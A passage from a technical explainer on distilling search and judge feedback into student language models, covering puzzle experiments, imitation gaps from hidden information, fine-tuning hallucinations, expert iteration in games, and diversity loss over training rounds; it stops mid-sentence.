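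The test was unrelated to the training prompts and consisted of 50 questions that sound sensible but rest on nonsense, which a good answer should point out. Only on-policy self-distillation clearly improved on the original model, reaching about the level of Gemini 3 Pro. Neither the student trained on its own revised outputs nor the one trained on the frozen copy's answers improved. On 50 rewritten questions that made sense, the self-distilled student remained as helpful as before, so it hadn't simply learned to object to everything.

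The comparison between the student's answers and the frozen copy's is the most informative, because the model and constitution were the same and the main difference was who wrote the training text. The result fits the idea that guidance is more useful on text the student would write itself. However, Baseten tested one small model and reports no margin of error, which would be about 14 points either way for a pass rate near 50% on 50 questions.

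Baseten's description of iterative SFT is also unclear. Baseten reports an "off-policy" and an "on-policy" variant, which should differ in which model writes the training outputs. But the student apparently writes both the first answer and the revisions in the off-policy variant, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only judges them. The on-policy variant uses Qwen at every stage, so the main difference seems to be the judge. Baseten also doesn't say whether it discarded answers that still failed after three rounds. If it kept them, some of the training data wasn't gold.

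Even a clean result would be about transfer to an unrelated skill, so it wouldn't contradict the clinical experiments, in which students trained on revised notes got better at writing the same kind of note.

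## Searches whose steps the student cannot reproduce

A gold output records only the result of a search. The clinic's student trains only on the finished note, so it can learn what the search found but has no examples of how to search.

This hardly matters for much of a clinical note. The penicillin allergy is in the transcript, and a careful enough model would include it in the first draft, so the search only corrected an oversight. Other searches find answers that even a careful model couldn't produce in one pass. Similarly, a person who sees only the finished grids of a thousand hard Sudoku puzzles learns the rules, but probably not how to solve a new puzzle.

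### Nine puzzles and their solvers

A developer could try to fix this by writing the search out and training on the text. Patel (2026), in *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, did this for nine kinds of puzzle from a public competition. For each kind, Patel wrote a program that solves the puzzle and prints its steps in words, then trained Nemotron-3-Nano on that text. The model has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3.5 billion of them for each token. Patel trained only an adapter about 3% as large as the model, because the competition limited the adapter's size. The test puzzles came from the same generators as the training puzzles, so a change in puzzle type can't explain the model's failures.

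| Task | Solver program | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Roman numerals, unit conversion, falling objects | 100% | about 100% |
| Word cipher | 100% | 99% |
| Hidden rule for changing eight bits | 98.9% | 67.8% |
| Equations with an unknown operation | 95.1% | 83% |
| The same, with an operation missing from the examples | 20.6% | 18% |
| Equations with symbols for digits | 71% | 1–7% |
| The same, with an operation missing from the examples | 59% | 2% |

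In the hardest puzzles, each symbol stands for a different digit, and another symbol stands for an unknown operation, such as addition or taking a remainder. In some puzzles the numbers also read backwards. The generator assigns the digits at random, so a solver can't infer a symbol's value from its appearance. The solver has to try some digits, check them against all the example equations, and go back when they conflict. Patel's program got 71% right, and about a quarter of the puzzles are ambiguous. The trained model never got above 7%, although Patel tried eleven ways of writing out the search, as well as reinforcement learning and training on the model's own successes.

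The model could do the arithmetic but often drew the wrong conclusions from it. Patel checked 7,566 lines from 100 of its solutions and found that the calculations on the main types of line were right 97–100% of the time, but the conclusions drawn from them were right only 16–57%. In one solution, the model needed a product ending in 4 and correctly wrote that 6 × 4 ends in 4, then concluded on the same line that nothing matched and discarded the correct operation.

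Patel attributes these errors to the training text, where "none matches" always follows numbers that justify it. The model can therefore learn where the phrase tends to appear without learning to check the numbers. When it writes its own solution, it uses the phrase where the numbers don't justify it. Half the solutions had gone wrong by their 552nd token, and later steps relied on the mistake. Training loss fell almost to zero in every run, so it didn't reveal the problem.

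Three other models, from the Llama, Qwen and gpt-oss families, scored between 1% and 4% after training on the same text. This is evidence against Patel's first suspicion, that the problem was Nemotron's unusual architecture, most of which compresses earlier text into a memory of fixed size.

The most direct test of the cause was to reveal the key, which gives the digit for each symbol. After training on puzzles with the full key, Nemotron solved 24 of 42, or 57%, compared with about 3% without it. With half the key, it solved 2 of 42. Patel concludes that the need to search causes the failure, and that even a partial search is enough to cause it. The full key also resolves ambiguous puzzles, but there are too few of those to explain such a large jump. Half the key still leaves five unknown digits, which can go in 120 different orders, so the low score with half the key is less surprising.

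The team that won the competition avoided the problem by doing most of the search in advance. It listed 4,205 patterns of repeated symbols that an equation can have, and worked out the possible digits and operations for each. Its model memorised this catalogue. For each new puzzle, the model recalled the candidates for the equation with the fewest possibilities and checked them against the other equations. The team scored 0.92 over all nine tasks, compared with a median of 0.85 among 4,355 teams.

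On the eight-bit task, the model learned to search only from its own attempts. Training on descriptions that Patel wrote by hand gave scores of 5–6%, because they jumped to a rule that Patel already knew. Some of the handwritten text was also in a style the model never used. The model could continue a solution in that style with 92–95% accuracy when given the start, but it never started one on its own. Training on the model's own successful solutions raised accuracy from 52.6% to 67.8%, and the share of answers cut off by the length limit fell from 18.6% to 0.2%.

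### How far the result generalises

Patel's title claims more than the experiments support. They cover one benchmark, with one training run per setting, adapters instead of full training, and a limit of 7,680 tokens per answer. The training sets for the symbol puzzles contained only 719 to 3,695 examples. Patel also gave the puzzles to two much larger models without training them. DeepSeek-V3.1 solved one in 20. The other model ran out of tokens every time, so its failures reflect the token limit more than its ability.

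The model could do some searches. Even with the full key, it had to find the unknown operation, apparently by testing candidates against the examples. The winning model also went back and forth among the candidates it recalled. The limit therefore seems to depend on how long the search is and how much it branches.

*ChainSearch* (2026) reports similar failures in a different arithmetic puzzle, and a partial fix. A model trained directly on the steps of a search algorithm made arithmetic errors and lost track of its position, even though its training loss looked stable. The researchers then trained a model first on random explorations, which had correct arithmetic and valid backtracking but did not have to reach the target. After further training on real solutions, it got 71% of answers right. More practice with the individual steps might therefore have fixed some of Patel's failures.

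### What a model can compute while it writes

Limits on the student's computation are also a general reason to expect some searches to be out of reach. A standard language model runs through a fixed number of layers for each token it writes. If one token takes at most $c$ operations, an output of $n$ tokens takes at most $cn$. (Attention to earlier text makes $c$ grow with length, but not enough to change the argument.) A student can't carry out a search that requires far more than $cn$ operations while it writes a short answer of $n$ tokens. The fixed number of layers also limits how many sequential steps the model can compute before it writes the next token.

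This argument limits only what the student computes after it reads the prompt. During training, the student may already have stored the answers, as in the winning team's catalogue, or learned a shortcut, which is how a game-playing network can choose good moves without a search. The argument applies only if there is no shorter way to get the answer, and for most practical tasks nobody knows whether there is one.

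A written chain of thought increases $n$. The text serves as memory, so the model can write down a candidate, check it, record the result and move on to the next, with little computation at each step. In principle, a long enough chain can carry out any search that a program could, so the practical limit is length. Patel's puzzle has about 50 billion combinations of digits and operations. If each took ten tokens to write, the token limit would leave room for fewer than 800 of them, so a solver can succeed only by ruling out most combinations without writing them down.

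Some models can do extra computation without writing it out, so their computation per token isn't fixed as it is in models that can't. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that repeat internal steps before they answer. In 32% of cases, the leading answer changed after staying the same for several steps. Accuracy was 34% higher in those cases than in the rest.

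Even when a model could carry out a search in writing, training on gold outputs may not teach it to. Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, prove this for a simple maze with $W$ branches, one of which ends at the target. Each branch has $K$ stages in a row, with $L$ parallel paths across each stage. The model chooses each move using only its current position and direction. It doesn't know which branch is right, so it often has to back out of a dead end.

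The gold outputs are the shortest routes to the target, so they contain no backward moves. SFT therefore teaches the model always to go forward when it faces forward, but leaves its behaviour when it faces backward unchanged. On the way out of a dead end, the model reaches a point at each stage where it has only one chance in $L+1$ of continuing backward. If it chooses wrongly, it turns round and goes all the way back to the dead end, as it was trained to do. The expected time to find the target grows in proportion to $WL^K$. A model trained by reinforcement learning trains on its own wrong turns, so it learns to back out directly and needs time proportional to $WK$.

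With 15 branches, 15 stages and 5 parallel paths, Wei and Kim's reinforcement-learning model needed about 900 steps. The corresponding figure for the SFT model, $WL^K$, is about 460 billion. A separate program that stopped the SFT model from repeating a move would reduce its time to the order of $WKL$. SFT also works well if the training data is the reinforcement-learning model's full routes, including wrong turns. The failure therefore comes from what the gold outputs leave out, not from the SFT loss itself. The difference should be much smaller in practice, though, because a real language model can use its whole context and has usually seen backtracking in earlier training.

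### Training on the search itself

*Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to put the search into the training data. It used Countdown, a game in which players combine four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Simple programs searched for solutions to 500,000 games and recorded every position they visited, including dead ends. The researchers trained one model from scratch on these records and another on the shortest correct solutions alone. Each had 250 million parameters.

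The model trained on searches solved 51% of new Countdown games, compared with 26% for the model trained on clean solutions. The search records reached a solution in only 57% of games, so the better model was trained on far fewer correct answers. This is direct evidence against the broad reading of Patel's title. However, Countdown is a much smaller problem, and each line of the search records restates the remaining numbers, so the model doesn't have to keep track of them.

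Length is also a problem. A search with five numbers instead of four can run to 60,000 tokens, but the model could read only 4,096. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) notes that Gandhi and colleagues shortened their searches with rules of thumb, which made the searches less successful. In *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), a program saves space by replacing the failed branch in the model's context with a short summary of what went wrong whenever the model backtracks.

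The two Countdown models also used very different amounts of computation, since a search takes many more tokens than a clean solution. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) made the comparison fairer by letting the model trained on clean solutions make many attempts, until it had used as much computation as the model trained on searches. They counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt was right. The model trained on clean solutions did better at Countdown, while the model trained on searches did better at hard Sudoku, where solutions take many more steps.

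The Countdown result arose because the search-trained model imitated the program it had learned from, including its inefficiencies, and tended to do badly on the same puzzles. Increasing the model's size from 3 million to 144 million parameters didn't help, because it was already close to the program's own success rate of 57%. Reinforcement learning then raised its score to nearly 70%. Similarly, after Gandhi and colleagues trained their model further on its own successful searches or by reinforcement learning, it solved about 36% of a sample of games that the programs had failed when they produced the training data.

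The original comparison is probably more useful, though, for a student that works without an evaluator. In Countdown, a simple calculation can pick out the right attempt, but the clinic would need its judge again to do so.

Results with pretrained language models are less impressive. *Project Aletheia* (2026) trained a small adapter on logic problems. The model never backtracked after training on clean solutions, and did so only occasionally after training on solutions that included failures. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), supervised fine-tuning made a model's reasoning longer on average but reduced backtracking from about 24 to 14 times per solution, so longer reasoning is a poor sign that a student has learned to search. Reinforcement learning left the total amount of backtracking almost unchanged and shifted it toward problems the model could solve.

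Searching also requires good judgement about which attempts to abandon, which is where Patel's model failed. Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Harness*, tried to teach a small model this part separately. Their agent completes tasks by typing computer commands. At each step, a 9-billion-parameter model proposes eight commands and a verifier chooses one. The agent completed 54.8% of tasks when the same small model was the verifier, and 68.0% when GPT-5.6 Sol was. Training the small verifier on 117,000 of GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons, including the reasoning, raised the completion rate only to 57.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol saw all eight commands at once while the small verifier compared them in pairs, so the figures aren't perfectly comparable. About two thirds of the remaining clear errors were about what a command meant or whether it would work in the current environment.

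The clinic could train its student to write the first draft, the judge's comments and the revision. Each note would then take several times as many tokens, and the student might learn to make mistakes so that it could correct them. Baseten's rationale-guided training restores part of the judge's criticism with fewer tokens. Baseten's students did nearly as well without writing out a rule first, which suggests that clinical notes mostly don't need a search at the time of writing.

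### When the teacher has seen more than the student

In all these examples, the prompt contained what the student needed. Imitation fails differently if the teacher or judge has information the student will not have.

Suppose the clinic's teacher can also read each patient's medication record. A patient mentions "my blood pressure pill", and the record gives the drug as amlodipine. Among patients who say this, 70% take 5 mg and 30% take 10 mg. Every gold note states the correct dose, so the judge accepts it. The student, however, sees only the transcript. If $u$ is the hidden information, the best the student can do under the SFT loss is to learn the average

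$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_u P(u \mid x)\, \pi_A(y \mid x, u).$$

The student will write "5 mg" in 70% of these notes and "10 mg" in the other 30%, so the dose will be wrong 42% of the time. It will never write "dose not stated", because no gold note says that. More training data or a larger student would only reproduce these proportions more accurately.

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) calls the resulting difference between teacher and student the *imitation gap*. In a simplified version of its main example, one of four doors hides a reward of 2, and the other three each hide a penalty of 2. A fifth door always gives a reward of 1. The teacher knows which door hides the reward of 2 and always opens it. The student imitates the teacher without knowing this, so it picks one of the four doors at random and averages −1. It would do better with the fifth door, but it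 doesn't learn to choose that door because the teacher never opens it.

The student often needs a way to find the missing information, but a teacher who already has that information has no reason to demonstrate one. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) gives the example of a fruit-picking robot that learns from people. The people can feel the fruit, but the robot can only look at it, so it may need to explore in ways that none of them showed it. Similarly, a student model trained on clinical notes may need to flag a missing dose, even though it has never seen a note that does.

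A wrong guess can also make the student more confident. In 2021, Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind described this problem as *delusion* in sequence models. In the gold notes, "amlodipine 5 mg" in the medication list is good evidence of what the record says, so a later line such as "continue 5 mg" follows. When the student guesses "5 mg", it treats its own guess as the same kind of evidence. The finished note is consistent, and a reader or judge without the record cannot see that the dose was invented.

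On-policy distillation, in which the teacher evaluates text that the student wrote, doesn't remove the problem. *PAST* (2026) proves that a student may learn nothing from a perfect teacher that has hidden information. In its example, the task is to write a string of $T$ zeros and ones in which every digit is the same. The student writes random digits, and the teacher has already seen the last one. The teacher recommends that digit at every position, so its own strings are always correct. But the student hasn't written the last digit yet, so given what it has written so far, the recommendation is equally likely to be zero or one, and training doesn't change how the student writes.

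Ordinary SFT on the teacher's strings would work perfectly here. Half of them are all zeros and half are all ones, so the student would learn to choose the first digit at random and then repeat it. The same behaviour produced the delusion about the dose. It does damage when only one answer is true, but here any consistent answer is acceptable.

The simplest precaution is to give the teacher and the judge the same information the student will have. If the judge needs the record to catch errors, the clinic can let it reject notes based on the record but keep the record's contents out of its comments. Gold notes should also say that a dose is missing when the transcript doesn't give one, so any criterion that demands a dose for every drug must change.

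### Facts the student does not know

The missing information can also be in the teacher's memory. A large teacher has memorized many facts that a small student has not, and its gold outputs will contain some of them. In 2024 Zorik Gekhman and colleagues found that as a model learns new facts through fine-tuning, it begins to give wrong answers to other factual questions it used to answer correctly.

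In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the finding and looked for its cause. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it could not. Its accuracy on a separate set of known facts rose to 93% as it learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. There was no such fall when they trained it only on known facts.

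One possible explanation is that the model had learned to answer every question, even when it did not know the answer. Kaplan and colleagues found stronger evidence for interference between similar facts. New facts about invented places with realistic names damaged the model's knowledge of real places, while a million new facts about items named with random codes did almost no damage. Adding a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model reduced the loss from 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

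Unsupported assertion is a different problem from this loss of old knowledge. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) studied it more directly in *Stick to What You Know*. They split the answers in an ordinary fine-tuning set into separate claims and, before fine-tuning the model, asked it five questions about each factual claim, with two attempts per question. They then removed any claim the model couldn't recall consistently from the training answers, which left about 79% of the factual claims.

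They then asked the trained models to write biographies of 500 people. The table compares a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the original answers with one trained on the edited answers.

| Training answers | Claims that were supported | Number of supported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| Edited | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

As Becker and colleagues acknowledge, the second model was more reliable mainly because it declined to write about half of the people. That may be worthwhile for a medical record, but a student that leaves out half of what it knows would be of little use as a general assistant. Replacing the training answers with the model's own unchecked answers did not help, because those also contained false claims.

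*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work that found fine-tuned models answer unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers in the unfamiliar examples from their training. If those answers contain confident facts, the student will probably invent confident facts, so there is a good case for including examples of admitting ignorance.

### Teachers that already know the answer

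A teacher can sometimes safely see more than its student. A mathematics problem contains everything needed to work out its answer, so seeing the answer only saves the teacher some work. The student can still reach the same answer if the teacher shows a route that the student could have found. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of such methods, likewise treats extra information as safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it will see, and harmful if the student has to take it for granted.

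Teachers given the answer often don't show steps that a student can use. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that a model shown a correct solution wrote short explanations that expressed little doubt. When the researchers asked it to include its uncertainty, the average length rose from 1,873 to 3,098, and some of the missing behaviour returned. In *Tailoring Teaching to Aptitude* (2026), training a student to match such a teacher made it explore less without making it more accurate. The review cites a relative loss of up to 17% for models that reason at length, although the same information helped models trained simply to follow instructions.

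The information shown to the teacher also affects the results. *DOPD* (2026) compared several kinds of hint and found that showing the teacher the final answer gave worse results than showing it nothing, while showing it a list of the main steps, without the detailed working, raised scores by 8 to 10 points. A rubric is closer to the list of steps, since it describes a good answer without providing one.

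Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained a teacher specifically to avoid the problem. The three researchers work at Sakana AI, a Japanese company. Their teacher receives a problem $x$ together with its solution $z$ and writes an explanation $e$. Leaving aside some details of averaging, its reward is

$$\log s(z \mid x, e) - \lambda\, D\big(\pi(e \mid x, z) \,\|\, s(e \mid x)\big),$$

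where $s$ gives the probabilities of a student model that has not seen the solution. The first term is high if the explanation makes the solution likely for the student. On its own, it would reward an explanation that just repeated the answer. The second term prevents this by penalising steps that are likely only for someone who already knows the solution.

Cetin and colleagues used a teacher with 7 billion parameters to explain about 17,000 mathematics and programming problems, then trained students on the explanations. Other students trained on cleaned-up reasoning from much larger models. The scores are averages over AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond.

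| Student size | Before training | Reasoning from larger models | Explanations from the 7-billion teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 39.2 | 46.6 | 49.5 |
| 32 billion | 53.2 | 71.5 | 73.2 |

The lead over the larger models is small; on AIME it is one problem out of 30 for each student. Even so, the small teacher did at least as well as the larger models, and it could teach a student more than four times its size. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) uses a similar idea. It trains teacher and student together and keeps the informed teacher close to what the student would do.

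Neither method can supply a fact that is missing from the prompt. If the transcript never gives the amlodipine dose, any explanation that arrives at "5 mg" contains a step the student couldn't have taken. Cetin and colleagues' reward would penalize that step, and the clinic could use the same measurement to find such steps in its gold notes, by flagging every dose or diagnosis to which the untrained student, given only the transcript, assigns a very low probability. Some of these would be correct details that the student had overlooked, so a person would have to check them against the transcript.

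## Repeating search and training

A student that falls short of its teacher's search can still run a search of its own. If it writes better first drafts than the model before it, its search should find better outputs too, and those can train another student. This loop, expert iteration, has three steps:

1. Search for good outputs with the current model.
2. Train a model on what the search found.
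3. Put the new model inside the search and return to step 1.

Anthony and colleagues tested one round of search and training in Hex. Their first search used only the rules of the game. Before each move, it played out 10,000 games, largely at random, and favoured the moves that tended to win. A network trained on the search's choices then won 87 of 162 games against it without searching. None of the language-model students compared earlier outperformed their teachers' searches. When the researchers used the network to guide which moves the search explored first, the guided search won 97% of its games against the original. Using the network halved the search's speed, but doubling the number of playouts in the original search gave a win rate of only 56%.

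The student also chose many of the positions it learned from. After a first batch of 100,000, the researchers let the network play and asked the search what it would do in the positions that came up. Three such batches raised the network's rating by 120 Elo. (Elo is a rating scale on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.)

### Why a new round can pass the old limit

In each round, the search limits what the student can learn. A better student raises that limit, as long as searching with it still finds better outputs than it produces in a single attempt.

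Best-of-N shows how quickly the rounds can compound. As before, if one draft scores no higher than some level with probability $F$, the best of $N$ drafts does so with probability $F^N$. If the student copies the selected outputs perfectly, $F^N$ describes its single drafts, and the best of $N$ of those gives

$$(F^N)^N = F^{N^2}.$$

Three rounds of best-of-8 therefore select as strongly as one round of best-of-512, but need 24 drafts per prompt instead of 512. Real student models copy the selected drafts imperfectly, so they gain less.

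With an evaluator that only accepts or rejects, a perfect student would learn everything it could about the prompts in its training set in one round. Later rounds help because real students are imperfect, and because a better student can solve prompts that the previous search failed to solve. On the hard half of the clinic's transcripts, each draft had about a 0.1% chance of passing, so at least one of eight drafts passed 0.8% of the time. If training on the easier transcripts raised the chance per draft to 5%, at least one of eight would pass 34% of the time. The game-writing loop of Zhou and colleagues more than doubled the number of training games it had solved this way.

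The loop stalls on a prompt if no attempt ever succeeds, which violates the coverage condition that Huang and colleagues studied. It also stalls if the evaluator no longer distinguishes the student's better outputs from its worse ones.

### Games with an exact evaluator

Games give the clearest measurements because the rules determine who won. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that started from completely random play (DeepMind, 2017), used expert iteration with one addition. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a network that learned to predict both the search's move probabilities and the winner of each game. The search relied on the network's estimates of who was ahead, and training on the real results kept correcting those estimates.

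After 40 days of training and 29 million games, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search. The network alone, playing its most probable move, was rated 3,055, slightly below AlphaGo Fan, the searching program that beat the European champion in 2015. By the usual Elo formula, the network alone would beat the version with search about once in 200,000 games, although the formula is unreliable for such a large rating gap. The search had five seconds per move in these ratings, compared with about 0.4 seconds in an earlier training run, so some of the gap probably reflects the longer search.

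*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested a single round of imitation in chess. Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, estimated the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, producing 15.3 billion estimates. A network with 270 million parameters learned to predict these estimates, then played by choosing the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

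The table compares networks with searches. The chess ratings come from one tournament and aren't comparable with the Go ratings.

| System | Network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 3,055 | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, chess | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Student of Stockfish, chess | 2,299 | 2,711 (Stockfish) |

The student was rated 412 points below its teacher, so it would score about 9% against it. In fast games against people it was rated 2,895, which is grandmaster level, but a chess master who looked at its games found occasional tactical mistakes. It saw only the current position, so it couldn't tell when a position was about to occur for the third time, which draws the game. When it was winning overwhelmingly, many moves looked equally good, and it could switch between winning plans without finishing any of them. The researchers therefore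 let Stockfish choose among the student's top five moves when all of them seemed almost certain to win, which means the play was not entirely free of search.

Part of the deficit came from the network's design. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, used a better representation of how squares relate. Their network reached 2,347 with about a thirtieth of the computation per move. They trained it on games from an earlier self-play loop, so the training data differed too.

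The Hex and chess experiments both suggest that a student should learn from more than the chosen move. In Hex, a network trained on how often the search had explored each move was 50 points stronger than one trained only on the final choice, although the two predicted that choice about equally well. In chess, a small network trained on scores for every move solved 83% of puzzles, compared with 66% for one trained on Stockfish's best moves. Ruoss and colleagues attribute most of that difference to the much larger number of labels. A set of gold outputs resembles the weaker kind of training data because it omits the rejected drafts' scores.

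How much search can training replace? Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks by self-play on Hex boards of various sizes and gave them different amounts of search. On the nine-by-nine board, ten times as much training computation replaced about fifteen times as much search, all the way down to a search of a single position. Suppose the original training costs $C$ and all the searches the model will ever run cost $S$. More training is then cheaper overall if

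$$10C + \frac{S}{15} < C + S,$$

which holds once $S$ exceeds about $9.6C$. A developer would therefore train more for a model that will answer millions of requests and search more for one that will answer only a few. Jones's best agents matched perfect play at this board size, so the game was small enough for training to capture nearly everything a search could find. The exchange rate may be worse where that isn't true.

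### Diminishing rounds in language models

Early results with language models were more modest. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) ran their version of the loop, ReST-EM, with Google's PaLM 2 models. In each round, the current model wrote 32 solutions to each math problem or 64 to each programming problem. The researchers kept up to ten correct solutions per problem and retrained the original model on them.

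In mathematics, most of the gain came in the first round. In programming, test scores fell in the second round, while scores on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since there were only 2,342 programming problems, about a third as many as in mathematics.

Multiple rounds still seemed better than one larger round. The largest model solved 41.0% of new mathematics problems after two rounds and 41.9% after three, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many samples. The 1.6-point difference between three rounds and the single larger round may be partly chance. In another experiment, accuracy fell slightly when the number of training problems doubled, which the researchers took as a possible sign of variation between training runs. The difference is also far smaller than perfect copying would give. Retraining the original model each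 time, instead of continuing from the last student, made little difference on the programming problems themselves but gave much better results on a different programming test.

The amount of data per round also matters. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports that when the amount stayed constant, models improved at first and then got worse, even though a reward model filtered the data. When the amount increased from round to round, models improved more smoothly and generally kept improving, though some declined after very extensive training.

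### New ability or greater reliability

Repeating search and training could teach a model to solve new problems, or make it succeed more often on problems it already solves occasionally. Researchers try to tell which happened by comparing success in one attempt with success in many. If only the single-attempt score rises, the model has probably become more reliable without gaining much ability.

Most results show more of the reliability effect. The model trained with ReST-EM beat the original at every number of attempts, usually by the most with a single attempt. In Zhou and colleagues' APPS experiment, training on correct programs raised single-attempt success by 5.1 points but success within eight attempts by only 3.3 points. Training on programs that failed their tests lowered the eight-attempt score by 3.2 points. Zhou and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Strozzi, which found that,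 on synthetic tasks, self-training only brought out what the base model could already do.

The model trained on correct programs also showed some sign of new ability, gaining 3.4 points on 96 test problems that the starting model had never solved. But whether a problem counts as "never solved" depends on the number of attempts. Suppose training raises the chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 0.01% to 5%. In 64 attempts, the starting model would have a 0.6% chance of solving it at least once, and the trained model a 96% chance. That would look like a new ability even though the starting model could already solve the problem very rarely.

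Go shows that many rounds of search and training can add ability in a practical sense. A program that plays at random would essentially never produce a champion's game, however many games it played. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and reached that level because each search only had to find moves somewhat better than the current network's, and because the actual winner was always known. Language-model experiments have usually run only a few rounds, often with evaluators that make mistakes, so they provide little evidence about what a long loop with an exact evaluator could do.

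### Loss of variety

The next round's search depends on varied attempts, but repeated training tends to reduce variety even when the evaluator has no preference.

Suppose a share $q$ of the student's good notes use bullet points, and the student learns this share from $n$ sampled notes. The next share, $q'$, is equal to $q$ on average, but random variation moves it up or down. The quantity $q(1-q)$, which is largest when the styles are evenly split, shrinks on average:

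$$\mathbb{E}[q'(1-q')] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)q(1-q).$$

With 20 notes, it falls by 5% per round and halves in about 14 rounds. With thousands of notes, the loss is very slow, so rare kinds of note are most at risk. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) proves a related result, that sampling noise can lower a language model's expected entropy even when the average update is zero.

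How fast variety declines also depends on the model. In *Break Step* (2026), models of 1 to 4 billion parameters repeatedly trained on their own filtered text. StableLM and Granite models lost vocabulary variety faster than Qwen models, and SmolLM2 lost it most slowly. These loops reused the same random seed in every round, so the ranking may not hold for ordinary sampling.

Some training methods actively favour the commoner style. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, studied a form of on-policy distillation in which the teacher is a copy of the student that has seen a correct answer $y^*$. They took the original model $\pi_0$ as a fixed teacher and added a penalty of weight $\beta$ for moving away from it. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, let $g(y)$ be the average of $\log[\pi_0(y \mid y^*)/\pi_0(y)]$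 over the correct answers the teacher might see. The best student is then

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{g(y)/(1+\beta)}.$$

The exponent is large for outputs that become more likely when the teacher is shown a typical correct answer. In the clinic's example, full-sentence notes outnumber equally good bullet-point notes by 4 to 1. Suppose showing the teacher a note in one style multiplies the odds of that style by 4. The teacher is shown a full-sentence note 80% of the time, so with no penalty the ratio rises to $4 \times 4^{0.8-0.2}$, or about 9 to 1. Repeating the procedure from the new model raises it to about 28 to 1. Rejection sampling and the ideal form of reinforcement learning with a penalty would both leave the ratio at 4 to 1.

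Nicolicioiu and colleagues then compared the method with reinforcement learning on four sets of science questions. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model and training | One attempt | At least one success in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 72.7 | 78.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B, reinforcement learning | 62.0 | 84.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B, self-distillation | 69.1 | 75.5 |

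The questions were multiple-choice, so a model can raise its 16-attempt score just by varying its guesses. A second task is therefore better evidence. Models had to find a route through a graph with both short and long routes to the target. Self-distillation gave good single-attempt scores, but the model learned only the easy routes. When the researchers removed links so that fewer routes worked, the model solved almost nothing. Showing the teacher more varied correct answers didn't help.

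*Beyond Imitation* (2026) also found that a method of this kind generally made a Qwen model's responses more alike than reinforcement learning did. Neither study measured training on gold outputs, where the main risks are sampling noise and a judge that prefers one style. Comparing whole outputs is a better way to track variety than measuring average uncertainty about the next token, which can be misleading. On the science questions, this uncertainty was higher for the self-distilled models, even though their extra attempts solved fewer new problems.

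### Where a fixed evaluator leads

With an imperfect evaluator, the long-run result depends on whether its errors are random or systematic. Take the judge that accepts 90% of correct notes and 5% of wrong ones, on transcripts where the teacher is right 2% of the time. If its errors are random each time it reads a note, each round multiplies the odds of a correct note by 18. A student that copied its data perfectly would be right 27% of the time after one round, 87% after two and 99% after three. If the judge always accepts the same wrong notes, the student stays at 27% after the first round, because everything it writes already passes.

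Best-of-N can make a systematic error more common with each round. In the earlier example, one draft in 1,000 contained a phrase that wrongly earned a perfect score from the judge, and the best of 16 drafts contained it 1.6% of the time. If training copies the selected outputs perfectly each time, three rounds of best-of-16 amount to best-of-4,096, which would put the phrase in 98% of outputs.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, worked out the long-run behaviour for linear regression, where a model estimates a set of numbers $\theta$ from noisy data. Their verifier uses its own estimate, $\theta_c$, and accepts any data point close enough to the prediction from $\theta_c$. In each round, the current model generates data, the verifier filters it, and the next estimate, $\hat\theta_k$, is computed from the accepted data.

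Suppose a model estimates a single number whose true value is 10. Its first estimate is 8, and the verifier accepts anything within 3 of 11. The verifier rejects values below 8, so the accepted values average more than 8, and training on them raises the next estimate. Over many rounds, the estimate passes 10 and settles near 11, so the error falls from 2 to 0 and then rises to about 1. If the first estimate were 9.5, the error would increase overall, from 0.5 to about 1.

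In general, let $E_k$ be the average squared distance between the estimate after $k$ rounds and the verifier's values $\theta_c$. Yi and colleagues prove that

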